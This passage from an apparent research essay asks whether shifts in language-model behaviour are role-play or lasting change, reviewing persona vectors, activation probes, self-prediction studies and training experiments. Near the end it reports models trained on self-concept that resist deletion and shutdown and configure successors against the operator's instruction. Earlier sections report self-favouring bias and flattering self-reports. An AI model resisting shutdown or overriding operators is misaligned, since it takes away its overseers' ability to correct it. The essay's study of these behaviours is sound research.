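- **An instruction to be neutral.** If the model was playing ChatGPT to please the user, asking it to be unbiased should have changed its behaviour sharply. Gemini's bias did not change and GPT-4o's fell only slightly.
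- **No assigned identity.** Without any system prompt, models still matched words such as "me" and "myself" with pleasant words.
- **Decisions that seemed real.** Models rated job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot for people who presented themselves as executives.

The job-candidate test used a difference-in-differences design. When GPT-4o had the identity of ChatGPT, it gave a score of 5.17 out of 7 to a candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When it had the identity of Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12. The assigned identity changed the gap between the candidates by about 0.25 points. Across all decisions, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons, although most of the differences were small.

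The experiments make it unlikely that the models were only complying with what they thought the researchers wanted (demand characteristics), but they do much less to rule out role-play. If a model takes on the character in its instructions, its preference should follow whatever name is in the prompt, even an invented one. Telling it to be neutral doesn't remove that character, since plenty of people who try to be fair still favour their own side. And a model without a system prompt still has the assistant persona from its training, so the model had a role even in the experiment that assigned no identity.

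A consequential choice is still worth including because it measures how much a shift matters, more than what kind of shift it is. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone who has sent money to a real bank account gets little comfort from hearing that the agent was only playing a swindler. Similarly, if an aggrieved Worker C approves different insurance claims, the operator has a problem whether or not the agent is playing a role. The test can also fail in the other direction if the agent recognises the scenario as a simulation and treats it as a game.

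### Persona vectors

All these tests measure only what a model writes or does. Researchers can look for a trait inside the network with persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To find the vector for flattery, for example, they give a model pairs of instructions, one to flatter the user and one to be candid, and ask it the same questions under both. They keep the answers that follow the instructions, average the model's activations over the flattering answers and over the candid ones, and subtract the second average from the first, as for the Assistant Axis.

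Researchers can then score any later activations by their position along the vector, as they do with the axis. A high score just before a reply predicts that the reply will show the trait, and a higher average score after training indicates that training has shifted the model towards it. The scores predict behaviour better when prompts openly call for different behaviour than when the differences are subtle.

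During a long task, an experimenter could track the score at every step without asking the agent questions, which would become part of its history. But a rising score doesn't rule out role-play. Researchers find the vector by making the model play a part, so a model that is only pretending to be a flatterer should also score higher.

Lampinen and colleagues found that this problem extends to directions that seem unrelated to roles. They trained a simple classifier to tell factual from non-factual answers using Gemma's activations. Then they told Gemma it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few examples, the classifier labeled false answers as factual and true answers as non-factual. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

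The researchers then trained a more robust classifier by including opposite-day examples. During a conversation about AI consciousness, the activations for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" still reversed, while those for basic science questions stayed roughly in place. In a scripted argument between an AI that claimed to be conscious and another that denied it, the activations swung back and forth over the turns. A lasting change of outlook would be unlikely to reverse that often, so the model seems to have been following whichever speaker's part it was reading.

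*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found the opposite problem, in which a role changed a model's answers but made little difference to its internal representations. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They then used a classifier for true and false statements to score claims that the person would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an invisible ether. Prompts and short lists of biographical facts got the model into character without making it represent such claims as true.

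Their results for training are more informative because they include behaviour. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The researchers tested how firmly a model held a claim by writing the claim as the model's own statement, then replying that many experts disagreed.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim | Used the claim in later reasoning |
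|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Fuller character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fuller training starts from a written account of the character's voice and worldview and adds the character's descriptions of itself. The last row isn't strictly comparable because it involves different claims, including denials of historical atrocities. The model in the top row gave the character's identity in 98% of its answers about itself, yet it usually abandoned the character's beliefs when challenged. A model can therefore identify itself as the character almost every time and still keep its ordinary view of the facts.

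It isn't clear why a conversation reversed the activations in one study while prompts barely changed them in the other. The studies used different models and classifiers. The conversations also included the disputed claims in the model's own turns, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mostly described a person and left the model to infer his beliefs. If that second difference is the reason, an agent that writes its opinions into its own history should show more internal change than one that only has a job description. Either way, answers that change without a change in activations are fairly good evidence of shallow role-play, though a change in activations has many possible explanations.

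### What a model can say about itself

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, give strong reasons not to rely on an agent's own answer about whether it was playing a part. They measured how 12 models and model variants behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. They then asked each model to predict its own rates, and scored the predictions by how well they correlated with the actual rates across the situations in an evaluation.

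When models predicted their own behavior from only a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04, close to zero. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. With the same questions, predictions of what "capable AI agents in general" would do had a correlation of 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. A model asked about itself seems to answer mostly from a general idea of how AI assistants behave.

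The one consistent effect of the word "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models were no better at this than smaller ones, as far as the data could show.

Blandfort and Pawar also gave models a record of their own past behaviour. This improved their predictions, but another model with the same record made better ones, and models did no better with their own record than with another model's. These results resemble Bem's view of people whose internal cues are weak. Instead of asking Worker C whether its job has changed it, an experimenter could therefore give the transcript to a different model and ask how an agent with that history would behave.

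An agent's self-report counts as an expressed value, but it isn't good evidence that the agent will act on that value or keep expressing it in another role. Claims such as "I was only playing a character" and "my values have not changed" need the same independent checks as any other answer.

### How far does a trained change spread?

Two studies from October 2026 changed models' weights and then looked for effects outside what the training covered. Their results show what a broad, persistent change looks like, and so what to look for after a long task.

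In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on 1,200 questions and answers about what the word "I" refers to. In different versions, "I" meant the model's weights, the program currently running, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. The answers stated what would and wouldn't count as the end of that self. They filtered out anything that expressed a wish, a value or an intention.

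Each version then objected more often to a proposal that would end the thing it identified with. The version that identified with its weights rejected their deletion 45 percentage points more often than the untrained model did, and the version that identified with the running program rejected its termination 52 points more often. The increase was only 8 points for the version that identified with its goal. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the models became less likely to object when the proposal would end something they didn't identify with, so they had not simply become more defensive.

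They also drew conclusions that nobody had trained into them. The version trained to identify with its weights accepted being shut down in 74% of cases if an identical copy would take over, but in only 18% if an unrelated model would. When they could configure a successor, the family, goal and preference versions made it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of cases, against the operator's instruction, compared with 4% for the untrained models.

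This is evidence that the shift is broad, but not much evidence that it persists. Hao and Ho measured choices between labelled options in hypothetical scenarios. They trained each version once, and no model had anything real to protect. A model that has learned to say "I end when these weights no longer exist" might be working out what a character with that belief would choose. Giving the models another role and repeating the scenarios would help distinguish this from a real shift.

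In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) did change the role. They trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from one belief about the self, such as being incapable or being worthy. The training prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. Clinicians wrote a test with 96 new situations, each with six possible responses, one for each belief. After training, the models chose the response that matched their belief 14 to 24 points more often than before, even on kinds of question left out of the training, such as what they would do or why an event had happened.

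Wu and colleagues then repeated the test with no system prompt, and again with a prompt that called the model a helpful assistant. Between 44% and 88% of the shift remained. The shift also affected unrelated behaviour. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, the models trained to be incapable chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained to be capable. They were also more likely to give up after someone told them an answer was wrong.

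One result resembles an authorship swap. Llama 3.1 8B shifted by 22.0 points when it was trained on the sentences as its own replies, and by 16.5 points when it was trained on the same sentences as the thoughts of someone named Sam. So three quarters of the effect remained when the model was not the author, although the difference in format makes the comparison inexact. The models trained on Sam's thoughts also changed their judgments of Sam more than their judgments of themselves.

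This may reflect style rather than belief, since the models tended to choose responses in the style of their training whatever the situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each response's appeal after a neutral prompt, the shift in Llama fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The effects on behaviour are harder to explain by style, because the training contained no factual questions.

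Breadth alone can't distinguish a changed disposition from a role, because a role can be broad too. When Wu and colleagues put the belief in the prompt instead of training it in, the effects on behaviour still appeared in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. In most of the models tested, a line in the prompt about being incapable also led to more "I don't know" answers.

A change of role is the better test, and the trained models provide a rough standard for it. An experimenter could leave Worker C's entire history in the context, tell the model that the job is over and that it is now a helpful assistant, and give it an unrelated task. The same instructions and task would follow a neutral history for comparison. If the shift falls to almost nothing, the model was playing a role as Worker C. If half of the shift remains, the history's effect is about as persistent as the beliefs Wu and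 colleagues trained into the weights.
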